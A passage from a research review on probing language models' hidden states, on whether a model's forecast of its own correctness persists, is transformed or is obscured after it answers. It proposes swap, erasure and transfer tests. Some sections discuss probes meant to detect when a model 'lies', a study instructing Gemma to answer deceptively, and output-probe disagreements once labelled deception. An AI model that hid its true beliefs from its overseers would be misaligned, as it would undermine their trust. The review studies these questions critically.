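| Qwen2.5 32B | 96% | 94% | 1% |

The table exaggerates the effect of model size, because the two models with 7 billion parameters were given a more forceful last line than Phi-4 and the 32-billion-parameter model. With the same wording, Qwen2.5 repeated the wrong answer 59 percent of the time at 7 billion parameters, 6 percent at 14 billion and 1 percent at 32 billion. Garcia didn't test larger models, but this trend suggests that they would mostly avoid repeating the wrong answer when the contradiction is this plain.

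Small models follow the last line even on problems where they can use the reasoning. Given the reasoning without its last line, Qwen2.5 3B solved 58 percent of 200 problems, compared with 6 percent from the question alone. With a forceful wrong line added, it repeated the wrong answer on 87 percent. So on at least 45 percent of the problems (58 + 87 − 100), the model could get the right answer from the reasoning but gave the wrong one when the text stated it. This fits the obscuring account well, though the hidden information here is the right answer, not a forecast of the model's success.

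The effect also depends on where the wrong answer appears. When Garcia put it in a header above the question, Qwen2.5 7B repeated it only 2 percent of the time. The model may have learned to copy whatever follows "The answer is" at the end of a solution, rather than to repeat any earlier answer. The base version of the model repeated the wrong answer 90 percent of the time, so instruction tuning isn't the main cause. Who wrote the reasoning also matters little, since Qwen2.5 3B repeated the wrong answer in 69 percent of cases when the solution was its own.

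The model seems to work out most of its answers as it writes its reasoning, rather than having them from the start. In a separate test, Garcia interrupted models as they wrote their own solutions and asked for the answer at once. Qwen2.5 3B was right on 1.5 percent of problems before it had written anything, 2 percent after one step, 14 percent after two, 27 percent after three and 56 percent with the full solution. Of the problems it eventually got right, it could answer fewer than 5 percent after the first step. The 7-billion-parameter model showed much the same pattern.

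These models therefore compute the answer gradually as they write, although a stated answer can override that work when they read the text back. The test doesn't show whether they could predict their success early on, since a model may classify a problem as easy before solving it.

### When the answer is out of view

If a written answer only outweighs other information, hiding the answer should give that information more influence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for each of 2,000 cities. They then let it answer again, often with advice supposedly from another model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5 percent when "xx" replaced it. It never changed a visible answer when it received no advice.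 GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to keep their first answer when they could see it.

More changes don't necessarily mean more correct answers, and some of the changes came from random sampling. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) did measure correctness, testing Qwen3.5-27B on multiple-choice questions that it got right only some of the time. When the model's first answer was wrong, Ni gave it a one-sentence note naming the right option. The model corrected 80.2 percent of these errors when the prompt left out its first answer and reasoning, but only 23.3 percent when the prompt included them.

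Seeing its first answer also made the model more likely to keep a right one. A note naming a wrong option led it to change 27.6 percent of its right answers when the first answer was hidden, and 1.9 percent when it was visible. The effect was almost the same when the prompt attributed the first answer to another participant. The model therefore seems to treat the earlier answer as evidence, and to give it little or no extra weight for having written it.

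The note did not cause all of these corrections. Rerunning the same prompt with no note and no earlier answer corrected 21.4 percent of the errors, compared with 8.5 percent when the earlier answer was visible. Decoding was greedy, so tiny rounding differences must have been enough to change many of these answers. Hiding an answer may have less effect on questions where the model favours one answer more strongly.

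*The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested models that answer questions about videos and found that removing a model's earlier replies made its final answers depend more on the video in all seven models. Replacing the replies with "Noted." improved results by 2.5 to 8.8 points in four of six models. In another of the six, accuracy fell from 20.8 to 7.9 percent because the model often answered "Noted." itself, so even a neutral replacement can affect later answers. Labelling an answer as wrong is not a substitute for hiding it, because *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that errors in the text kept influencing a model's reasoning even after explicit signals that they were errors.

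Recovery of this kind counts against strict consumption, which requires the information to be absent from the hidden states, the cache and the text. Hiding an answer adds nothing to the question, so if the model then does better without outside help, it must be using information from the question. In a model with full attention, writing an answer doesn't change the question's cached states, so this information was available all along, as was the forecast at the colon.

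Weak consumption is still possible, because the hidden states computed after the answer could no longer contain the forecast even though the model recovers when the answer is hidden. Hiding the answer also removes those states, and the model may work out its new reply from the question again.

These results are also consistent with the transformation account. If the model forms a judgement favouring the written answer at the line break, hiding the answer also removes that judgement, and the model becomes more likely to change its answer. But the results don't show that the model forms this judgement from its earlier forecast.

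The explanation that a visible answer obscures the model's information fits best where hiding the answer improves accuracy, as it did in four of the video models and for Qwen's wrong first answers. In those cases, the answer kept the model from using information it still had.

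## Experiments that would separate the three accounts

Roy and colleagues measured a fall in AUROC from 0.66 to 0.58 in Pythia-1.4B. These values correspond to signal strengths of about 0.41 and 0.20, so the forecast became about half as large relative to the other variation in the hidden state. The forecast itself may have shrunk by half, the irrelevant variation along the probe's direction may have doubled, or the forecast may have changed into a form that a linear probe detects less well. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) reports a similar fall early in a model's reasoning, followed by a rise as the answer approaches. The paper suggests that information about the question has less influence further from the prompt, but a score alone can't show what happened to that information.

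### Seven tests

The table lists seven tests and what each account predicts for a transformer with full attention. "Consumption" has its weak sense here because the cache still holds the earlier states.

| Test | Consumption | Transformation | Obscuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Same target: predict the success rate before and after the answer | Much less readable after | Readable in another direction, or partly replaced by a verdict | Equally readable before and after |
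| 2. Transfer: use the pre-answer probe after the answer | Fails, even with alignment | Fails unchanged, works with alignment | Works unchanged |
| 3. Swap: change the forecast in the prompt's stored states, keep the tokens | Later judgement stays the same | Later judgement follows the new forecast | Later hidden states follow it, the output doesn't |
| 4. Erasure: remove the forecast before the answer | Later verdict stays the same | Later verdict becomes less accurate | Output stays the same until something removes the obstacle |
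| 5. Answer: own, substituted or removed | Success rate readable only without an answer | Judgement depends on both forecast and answer | Success rate always readable, but stated well only without an answer |
| 6. Threshold: move the yes-or-no cut-off | Little improvement | No fixed prediction | Large improvement, if the threshold is the obstacle |
| 7. Architecture: compare with a recurrent model | Recurrent state loses the forecast, the transformer's cache keeps it | Similar change in both | Readable after the answer in both |

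No single experiment in the table is enough to separate the three accounts. For example, the alignment in the transfer test would fail if the model's prediction of whether it will answer correctly had turned into a judgment of whether it did, so a failure there is consistent with both transformation and consumption.

### Keeping the target fixed

For the same-target test, the model answers each question 21 times with sampling. One answer supplies the hidden states, and the other twenty give an estimate of the success rate. The estimate excludes the probed answer because a probe at the line break could otherwise predict part of the estimate by detecting whether that answer was right. Researchers train one new probe at the colon and another at the line break, both to predict the success rate. They should compare right answers only with right answers and wrong ones only with wrong ones.

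Twenty answers still give a noisy estimate. If $p$ is a question's true success rate and $n$ is the number of answers used, even a perfect forecast can explain only this share of the variation in the estimates:

$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mathrm{Var}(p) + \mathrm{E}[p(1-p)]/n}$$

When success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this limit simplifies to $n/(n+2)$, which is 0.91 with twenty answers and 0.33 with one.

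The same samples can be used to test the verdict by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with five solutions to each of 50 maths problems. Their probe read the last token of the finished solution. In three of the four models in their main comparison, it gave wrong solutions error scores 0.55 to 0.69 standard deviations higher than right solutions to the same problem. In the fourth, Qwen2.5-14B, the difference was 0.13, and in a fifth model, trained for reasoning, wrong solutions scored slightly lower than right ones.

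These differences are modest. If the scores are normally distributed, the difference of 0.55 found in Qwen2.5-3B corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. The paper's headline score for that model, measured across different problems, is 0.95, so much of it seems to come from recognising hard problems. The 0.65 is also uncertain, because only 18 problems had both right and wrong solutions.

Liu and colleagues retrained their correctness classifier without the question's hidden states, and its score hardly changed. Leaving out the answer's hidden states had the largest effect, but lowered the AUROC by only 0.013 to 0.032 in the comparisons they highlight. They conclude that the correctness signal is concentrated in the answer's tokens. However, those tokens have attended to the question, and the classifier was trained to predict a verdict on the answer, so the result doesn't show whether a forecast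 made before the answer is still present afterward.

### Moving a probe across the answer

The transfer test takes the weights $w$ of a probe trained at the colon and applies them at the line break. If they fail, the next step is to learn a matrix $M$ that estimates the earlier hidden state from the later one:

$$M = \arg\min_M \sum_i \big\lVert h_i^{\text{before}} - M h_i^{\text{after}} \big\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert M \rVert^2, \qquad \text{score} = w^{\top} M h^{\text{after}}$$

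$M$ must be trained without correctness labels. Otherwise $w^{\top}M$ would be a new probe, and its success would be little evidence about the old one. Even without labels, $w^{\top}M$ is a linear probe on the later state, so it can't outperform the best fresh one, but it can show that what the fresh probe finds matches the earlier forecast.

A failed transfer can also mean that the original probe was poor, so the transfer test should run in both directions. Kirin's looped model makes four passes through its layers, and he moved probes that rank finished answers from one pass to another. Probes trained on the first pass lost 0.11 to 0.21 in accuracy when used on the last. In the other direction, at two of the three layers tested, probes trained on the last pass came within 0.02 of the first pass's own probes when used on the first pass. The model stored the information in largely the same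 direction in both passes, but the signal in the first was too weak to estimate that direction well.

### Changing the forecast while keeping the text

Suppose the model is about to judge "The Vedas" as an answer. The swap test leaves the question and answer in place but replaces the forecast with one from a question that the model nearly always gets wrong. If $\hat w$ is the forecast direction, scaled to length one, and $s_{\text{donor}}$ is the other question's score, the edit is

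$$h' = h + (s_{\text{donor}} - \hat w^{\top}h)\,\hat w$$

The edit changes only the component along $\hat w$, so later positions still have nearly all the information about the four holy books. The model then processes the same answer tokens, and the researchers measure the judgement at the line break and the final "yes" or "no". The edit should cover every prompt position and layer where the forecast is decodable, because the forecast could otherwise reach later positions from an unedited copy.

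One important control is to move the states equally far in random directions, which shows how much any edit of that size affects the judgement. Another is to check that the edited states remain within the model's normal range. Kumaran and colleagues checked this in their study of stated confidence and found that their interventions changed hidden states no more than states normally differ between examples.

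### Erasing the forecast

The erasure test uses *amnesic probing*, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Amnesic Probing* to find out whether a model uses a property that a probe can decode. They tested BERT, an older Google model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They removed the property from BERT's hidden states, let the model finish its computation, and measured how much worse it did.

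A probe could tell with 85 percent accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59 percent for always guessing the more common answer. Yet removing this information slightly raised BERT's accuracy at predicting words, from 94.0 to 94.2 percent. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removing the property affected BERT's word predictions. A probe that accurately reads the forecast at the colon is therefore weak evidence that the later judgement uses the forecast.

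The simplest way to remove a property is to delete the probe's direction:

$$\tilde h = h - (\hat w^{\top}h)\,\hat w$$

A new probe can often still find the property afterwards. Elazar and colleagues therefore used *iterative nullspace projection*, which trains a probe, deletes its directions, and repeats until no new probe succeeds. This can destroy most of the hidden state. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with two methods that remove less. The table shows its results for removing each word's grammatical role. BERT's accuracy was 94.1 percent before any removal.

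| Method | Projections | Accuracy after removing the property | Accuracy after the same number of random projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative nullspace projection | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

BERT's hidden states have only 768 numbers, so the iterative method left almost nothing of them, and random deletions did even more damage. Without the random control, the fall to 8.7 percent would have looked like strong evidence that BERT depends on grammatical roles. The gentler methods do provide evidence of this dependence, but they show a much smaller effect.

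*LEACE* (2023) proves exactly what linear erasure requires. No linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average hidden state, which is equivalent to zero covariance between each number in the state and the label. The method achieves this with the smallest possible average change to the states. It also works for a continuous target such as a success rate, if the probes use squared error. With a single target, the general formula reduces to

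$$r(h) = h - \sigma\,\frac{\beta^{\top}(h-\mu)}{\beta^{\top}\sigma}, \qquad \beta = \Sigma^{-1}\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the average state, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the states, and $\sigma$ lists the covariance of each number with the success rate. The weights $\beta$ are those of the best linear probe. The formula uses this probe to measure the forecast, but it subtracts along $\sigma$ instead of along the probe's own direction.

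For example, suppose the state has two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. Their covariances with the success rate are 0.5 and 0.3. The best probe uses only $h_1$, because $h_2$ adds nothing once $h_1$ is known. Deleting the probe's direction removes $h_1$ but leaves $h_2$, which still predicts success. LEACE removes $h_1$ and replaces $h_2$ with $h_2 - 0.6h_1$, whose covariance with the success rate is $0.3 - 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0$.

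Later layers can rebuild information that an edit removed at an earlier layer, so *LEACE* also describes *concept scrubbing*, which erases a property at each layer in turn and fits each eraser to states already changed by the earlier ones. In the seven language models tested, scrubbing information about parts of speech made the models much worse at predicting text, while erasing random directions had little or no effect. The forecast test would need this kind of erasure at every prompt position, with the answer's tokens held fixed.

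Erasure can still fail. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only the data used to fit the eraser, and that nonlinear predictors may still recover the property. The model is nonlinear, so the later judgement might still use a forecast that every linear probe misses. *LEACE* suggests that preventing every nonlinear predictor from recovering a property may be impractical without destroying other information.

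The eraser can also remove too much. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that when a property correlates with features needed for the main task, projecting out the probe's direction can damage those features. A forecast correlates with the question's subject and with how famous the people in it are, and the model may need both features to judge an answer afresh. The verdict could then become less accurate after erasure even if the model had not used the forecast to reach it.

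*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measures both problems with validation probes trained on separate data. It defines *completeness* as how fully an edit changes the target property and *selectivity* as how little it changes other properties. In BERT, no method scored well on both at every layer. Edits that replaced one value with another, such as singular with plural, were more reliable than edits that removed the property. The paper didn't test LEACE, but its results are a reason to run the swap test alongside the erasure test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also treats the two kinds of edit as complementary, since removal tests whether behaviour depends on the information and patching tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour.

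Even after a perfect erasure, the model may work out the forecast again from the question. A validation probe for the success rate at the line break would detect this. The experiment must also compare verdicts across different questions. If the model just adds the forecast to its evidence about the answer, the forecast cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same question, so erasing it would not affect that comparison.

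Yuan and colleagues ran something close to this test while models were solving maths problems. They subtracted a multiple of the hidden state's component along the probe's error direction, where a multiple of one removes the component entirely. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 53 to 55 percent in Qwen2.5-3B and from 60 to 61 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. They also mixed hidden states from correct solutions into new attempts. An equal mix reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 65 percent to zero on problems it sometimes solved.

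They conclude that the signal is diagnostic and has no causal role. The mixing experiment is poor evidence for this, because states from a different text can disrupt a solution whatever the error signal does. In the larger model, subtracting the error direction raised accuracy on such problems from 33 to 47 percent, but that would be a rise from 5 to 7 problems out of 15. Both experiments also measured whether the model solved the problem, whereas the erasure test measures whether its later judgement of a fixed answer changes.

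### Splitting a probe into features

A probe's direction may combine some information that drives the output with some that only helps the probe. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, separated the two with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, many of which people can interpret. Each dictionary direction $d_i$ is a feature, and $f_i$ is how active it is:

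$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad w^{\top}h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^{\top}d_i)$$

Tiwari and colleagues used a dictionary of 16,384 features for one layer of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They asked the model whether factual statements were true or false and instructed it to answer deceptively. They ranked the features by their alignment with a truth probe, $|w^{\top}d_i|$, and then by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each feature. Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both rankings.

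They then removed features by subtracting $f_i d_i$. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists reversed 13 percent of the model's answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe reversed 6 percent, and removing 16 random features reversed 1 percent. Yet removing the probe-only features changed the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared ones. When the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap in reversed answers was smaller, at 12.2 percent for shared features and 8.5 percent for probe-only ones.

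In a check of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. A shift in the threshold between the two words would produce much the same pattern. The experiment therefore shows that the shared features influence the answer, but not that the model uses them to distinguish true statements from false ones. The dictionary also did not capture about a fifth of the variation in the hidden states, and some of the probe's signal could be in that part.

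The method would still improve the swap and erasure tests. Researchers could split a forecast probe at the colon into features, find the ones that affect the judgement at the line break, and edit only those. If these features represent fame or subject, the judgement depends on properties of the question that happen to predict success. Tiwari and colleagues used a probe for the truth of supplied statements, so we don't know how a forecast probe would split.

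### Changing the answer, the threshold or the architecture

In the answer test, the model estimates how likely it is to know the answer to a question when the text contains its own answer, a substituted answer, or no answer. The correct estimate in all three cases is the model's success rate on that question, so any change in the estimate's accuracy comes from the text. Substitutes should match the original answers in length and probability, because the model could easily reject a strange answer.

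Armstrong's experiment with inserted answers is a good example to follow. He chose layers and directions using half of his subjects and measured the effects on the other half. He also checked whether his edits damaged the model in general. In Gemma-2-27B, removing his direction at every position increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 1,440 percent. Leaving the first token of the text unedited reduced the increase to 10 percent. If the model's judgement became less accurate after the edit at every position, that would be very weak evidence about the direction's role, because the edit also damages the model's general ability to predict text.

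The threshold test takes the least work. Researchers fit a new cut-off for "yes" on half of the questions, separately for each prompt, and apply it to the other half. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, accuracy tended to be lower the further the model's preferences lay from the threshold (a rank correlation of −0.93 across 90 combinations of model and prompt).

For the architecture test, the two models should have similar sizes and training data. Mamba and Pythia are a natural pair because both were trained on the Pile, a text collection. The probes must read Mamba's recurrent state as well as the hidden states passed between its layers. Adding filler text after the answer would show whether the forecast fades with distance.

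### Sample sizes and statistics

At an AUROC near 0.65, an experiment needs about 2,600 test questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true fall of 0.03 between two positions, if the errors in the two scores have a correlation of 0.5. It needs about 5,200 if the errors are independent. *The First Token Knows* (2026) estimates that doubling its sample from 1,000 to 2,000 questions would narrow its intervals by only about 0.007.

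If the probe truly ranks 55 percent of pairs correctly, comparisons within questions need about 780 questions that have both a right and a wrong answer. A pilot run can find questions of medium difficulty, but the main test should use new samples because some questions will qualify only by luck in the pilot.

Answers to the same question are not independent, so confidence intervals should come from resampling whole questions, as Kirin's do. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* resamples whole logical forms, because questions of the same form resemble each other. Researchers must also choose the layer without using the test data and compare every probe with a baseline that includes the known confounds.

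The consumption account predicts no effect in the swap and erasure tests, but a wide interval around zero is not evidence of no effect. Researchers should decide in advance on the smallest change that would matter, for example 0.02 in AUROC, and accept "no effect" only if the whole interval lies within that distance of zero.

### A worked example with invented results

The results in this table are invented. They describe an imaginary transformer with full attention and, in the last row, an imaginary recurrent model trained on the same data.

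| Test | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Same target | Fresh probes explain 40% of the variation in success rates at the colon and 24% at the line break |
| Transfer | The colon's probe explains 3% at the line break, or 22% with alignment |
| Swap | Changing a low forecast to a high one raises approval of the same answers from 61% to 72%; random edits raise it to 62% |
| Erasure | The later verdict's AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.74; random erasure leaves it at 0.80 |
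| Answer | The model approves 81% of its own answers and 35% of substitutes; in both groups, approval rises with the forecast |
| Threshold | The best cut-off raises the accuracy of the judgements from 78% to 79% |
| Architecture | The recurrent model's figures are 38% before a short answer, 21% after it and 4% after 500 more tokens |

The fall from 40 to 24 percent is evidence against obscuring as the whole explanation, because obscuring alone would leave the forecast equally readable. The fall is consistent with both consumption and transformation. In the transfer test, the aligned probe recovers 22 percent, so nearly all of the remaining 24 percent is the old forecast in a different direction.

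The swap and erasure results are then evidence that consumption isn't the whole explanation. Swapping only the forecast changes the later judgement, and erasing the forecast makes the judgement less accurate. By the formula for combining independent signals, the fall in AUROC from 0.80 to 0.74 means the forecast contributed as much as a separate signal with an AUROC of about 0.71. The judgement also depends on the particular answer, and the threshold is already about right.

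We would conclude that the model turns part of its forecast into a judgement of its answer. The other 16 percentage points might be missing from the later states or present in a form that linear probes can't read. The recurrent model seems to do something similar over a short answer but loses most of the forecast over a longer text.

The outcome would be mixed if moving the threshold raised the accuracy of the judgements from 78 to 86 percent and the other results stayed the same. Transformation would still explain how the judgement forms, and obscuring would explain why the model often fails to express it.

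If the first test showed a rise from 40 to 55 percent, but the swap and erasure tests showed no effect and a text classifier gained nothing from seeing the answer, the model would have made a new and better forecast after answering, without using the old one. None of the three accounts would explain this, because they all concern information the model held before it answered. The extra positions may have let the model do more computation on the question.

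### Which tests researchers have run

Researchers have run parts of five of the seven tests. For the same-target test, Kirin compared answers to the same question, as did Yuan and colleagues. Miftakhova and Zaytsev trained probes on success rates but evaluated them on single answers. Nobody seems to have predicted the success rate itself at both positions. The experiments on Gemma's stated confidence cover part of the swap test, and Yuan and colleagues deleted an error direction, which covers part of the erasure test. Neither study changed only the forecast and then measured the later judgement.

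For the answer test, Kumaran and colleagues substituted answers and Ni compared visible answers with hidden ones, but neither study kept the success rate as the target throughout. No one has yet tried the threshold repair on a model's judgements of its own open-ended answers.

Nobody appears to have run the transfer or architecture tests. Kirin moved probes between passes through the same layers but not across an answer. Roy and colleagues list recurrent models like Mamba among the architectures they did not test. The transfer test would be the easiest to run, because a group that has saved hidden states from both positions would not need to run the language model again.

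## What "awareness", "forgetting" and "moral awareness" add to the measurements

An AUROC can't by itself support the claim that a model has forgotten something when a probe's score falls after an answer, or that the model knows it is wrong when a probe predicts errors. Writers can easily slip into these descriptions because they are easier to read than "correctness is decodable with an AUROC of 0.66".

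### Forgetting

We use "forgot" for three different failures, and each has a counterpart in a language model. Someone who leaves a quiz question about the four holy books of Hinduism blank may have lost the name for good, or may still have it in memory but recall it only when a friend says "Ved". They may also have the knowledge but fail to apply it, like someone who forgets to carry a digit in a sum they know how to do.

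| Sense of "forgot" | What happens to the forecast | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | It is absent from everything the model can still read | No predictor can recover it from the current states, the cache and the text |
| Failed retrieval | The cache keeps it, but later positions don't fetch it | A probe works on the cached state and fails on later ones, and forcing attention to the colon restores the signal |
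| Non-use | Later positions have it, but the output doesn't depend on it | A probe works on the later states, and changing the forecast there leaves the output the same |

A lower probe score at a later position is consistent with erasure, failed retrieval and non-use. In Pythia-1.4B, the score fell from 0.66 to 0.58, which roughly halved the strength of the signal. A recurrent model could produce this fall through partial erasure, by overwriting half of the old value. A transformer could produce it through failed retrieval, by giving the colon half as much attention. The score could also fall if the later position copied the forecast in full but the answer's tokens doubled the spread of the scores. This would be non-use if the output didn't depend on the forecast.

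Pythia has full attention, so it cannot erase information during a short answer. We know this from the architecture, not from the probe.

"Forgot" also implies that the model could use the forecast earlier, which no experiment has shown. The word fits DeLise and Cromelin's secret codes much better, because the models could pick out the code until the researchers discarded both the cache and the part of the text containing the code. To say the same about correctness, we would need evidence that a model used its forecast at one point, perhaps to decide whether to hedge, and later could not.

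### Knowing and being aware

"The model knows" suggests that the model can use the information, and "the model is aware" suggests that it can also report it. The best case for such language comes from experiments that Anthropic published in 2025 as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The paper sets four conditions for a model's report about its own internal state:

- The report is accurate.
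- It depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different report.
- The influence doesn't pass through text that the model has already written.
- The model represents the fact that it is in this state, and doesn't just turn the state into words.

The last condition excludes a model that completes "I am thinking about" with "love" only because someone has stimulated neurons that favour that word.

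To test for such reports, the researchers first made a vector for a known concept. They asked the model about a word, recorded its hidden state just before the reply, and subtracted the average hidden state for other words. They then added this vector to the model's hidden states while asking whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The vectors also didn't make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions it normally answered "no", so a general push towards "yes" doesn't explain the result.

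Another experiment bears more directly on what information remains available after a model answers. The researchers inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When they added the vector for "bread" to the hidden states before the reply, the model more often said it had intended the word, and sometimes invented a reason. Adding the vector after the reply had no similar effect. The model's later report therefore depended on states from before the reply, and a model would need similar access to earlier states to report an earlier forecast.

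The paper doesn't directly demonstrate the fourth condition. It suggests that several narrow mechanisms could explain the results, such as one that detects unusual activity and another that compares a word with the model's earlier prediction. The success rate depended on the prompt. When the researchers asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injection.

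Another of the paper's findings may have an even simpler explanation. While copying a sentence, models represented an unrelated word such as "aquariums" more strongly if the prompt told them to think about it than if they were told not to. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* reports the same effect in 14 open models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, and finds no clear trend with size. Its authors suspect that the instruction just marks the word as deserving attention.

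None of these experiments tested a model's information about its own correctness. Gemma's stated confidence comes closest. It partly meets the condition of causal dependence, because swapping the state at the line break changed the stated confidence. It is less clear whether it meets the condition about written text, because the state at the line break depends on the written answer, which another reader could also assess. Models can also report on their knowledge without examining it. The Anthropic paper cites a case in which the mechanism that recognised a familiar name seemed to work separately from the mechanisms that retrieved facts about it. A model could then say "I know this" because the name is familiar, even if it cannot recall the fact.

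### What belief probes find

Azaria and Mitchell called their paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. Two philosophers later rebuilt its classifier for LLaMA 30B and tested it on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". When they trained it on sentences that were almost all affirmative, its accuracy was below chance in five of six tests. Its accuracy was still poor when they added some negated sentences to the training data. A classifier that detected what the model believed should have worked on negated sentences too, so this one had probably learned something that merely correlated with truth in the original sentences.

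They also give a general reason to expect this. People can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and such statements also tend to be widely believed and to appear in textbooks. A probe that detects any of these properties will do well on the test.

Another method does without labels. It looks for a direction that assigns probabilities adding up to 1 to a statement and its negation, as a consistent believer would. But for any statement $x$ and any property $P$,

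$$\Pr(x \wedge P) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P) = 1$$

If $P$ is "commonly believed", a probe for "true and commonly believed" satisfies the rule as well as a probe for "true". On LLaMA 30B, the method's accuracy was between 50 and 57 percent, where 50 is the minimum. The two philosophers leave open whether language models have beliefs. They argue that tracking the truth could help a model predict text, so whether models do so is an empirical question, which these probes haven't settled.

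Even a good probe may disagree with the output for mundane reasons. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu and colleagues compared probes with outputs on three sets of questions, using the older models GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They sorted the disagreements into three kinds. In *confabulation*, the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. In *heterogeneity*, the probe and the output are each better on different questions. In the third kind, which earlier work had called *deception*, the probe is confidently right and the output is confidently wrong.

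Suppose the output gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 and the probe gives "no" a probability of 0.55. If the answer is "no", the probe counts as right. But 0.55 is weak evidence that the model knew the answer, and its error looks more like overconfidence than concealment.

Most disagreements were of the first two kinds. On science questions, GPT-J's output was right 84.1 percent of the time and the probe 88.6 percent, but a weighted average of the two was right 90.5 percent of the time. The output therefore contained some information that the probe missed, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the output conceals a truth the probe detects.

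Confident contradictions were common only on CREAK, a set of true and false claims on which the probe also made many errors. GPT-J's output was right 50.4 percent of the time on CREAK, about what guessing would give, and the researchers suspect that a better prompt would have changed the result. They kept the word "deception" for consistency with earlier work but say it implies no intention. They think a confident contradiction is necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and say another.

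### What "moral awareness" would require

A wrong answer to a trivia question is not a moral wrong. To call an internal signal "moral awareness", researchers would have to show that the model represents moral wrongness separately from factual error, difficulty and topic, and that this representation affects what the model does.

The phrase "moral awareness" seems to be rare in research on hidden states, but some papers make similar claims and give reasons for them. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) concludes that models "retain knowledge about deontological choices", meaning choices about what one should and shouldn't do. It also reports a "moral direction" that can be used to steer generated text away from toxic language, so its claim rests on an effect as well as a correlation. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) derives directions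 from short moral scenarios, tests them on online comments that people had labelled, and then uses them to shift the model's moral behaviour. That is better evidence than a probe's score, although a direction can shift moral answers without being specific to morality.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trains probes to distinguish sentences about moral matters from matched neutral ones. Because the comparison sentences are neutral, such a probe could succeed by detecting that a sentence is about fairness or loyalty, even if nothing in the hidden state marks an act as wrong.

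*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) provides the best test so far. The researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a few words, so that one phrase is better morally, better by another standard such as prudence or etiquette, or better only as a description. Five people rated the pairs without knowing the intended categories, and 227 pairs passed. In each of 14 models, the researchers then examined the ten attention heads that their earlier search had linked to moral verdicts.

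These heads also contribute to judgments about other norms. When the prompt included the word "morally", their share of the total effect was the same for moral pairs as for pairs about other norms (a ratio of 1.00, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90. The models seem to use much the same components to judge a theft, a rude remark and a careless shortcut. Many of the sparse autoencoder features that the researchers had identified as moral responded mostly to the word "morally".

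The models could still tell the categories apart. When asked which category a pair belonged to, they favoured the annotators' choice in 81 to 92 percent of cases. The researchers also removed the direction for the moral category or replaced it with another category's. In seven of the eight models tested, this made the preference for the better phrase 2 to 11 percent weaker in moral pairs, and it affected other pairs less. So these models represent that a judgement is a moral one, and this has a small effect on the judgement. But the phrases described other people's conduct, and the experiment doesn't show that a model applies the same category to its own answers.

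### Moral framing that a model doesn't act on

A model can also represent something morally relevant without using it in its verdicts. In *Decoded but Unused* (2026), Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz described each of 100 events from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* in both sympathetic and condemning terms. They gave the descriptions to Gemma-3-4B before and after instruction tuning, and measured how strongly each version preferred "Yes" to "No" when asked whether the actions were justified.

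| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for the framing | 92% | 97% |
| Change in the preference for "Yes" from sympathetic framing (logits) | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| Alignment of framing and verdict at layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The alignment is the cosine of the angle between two directions. One runs from the average hidden state for condemning texts to the average for sympathetic ones, and the other separates "Yes" from "No" in the output. Before tuning, the two directions were almost at right angles. After tuning, disabling ten attention heads reduced the effect of the framing by 59 percent, while disabling random heads didn't reduce it. The researchers conclude that tuning changed how the model uses the representation, not whether the representation exists.

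This is a clear example of information that can be decoded but doesn't affect a particular output. The untuned model may still have used the framing in other ways. A base model is trained to continue text, so it might continue a sympathetic passage in the same tone, while its preference between "Yes" and "No" means very little.

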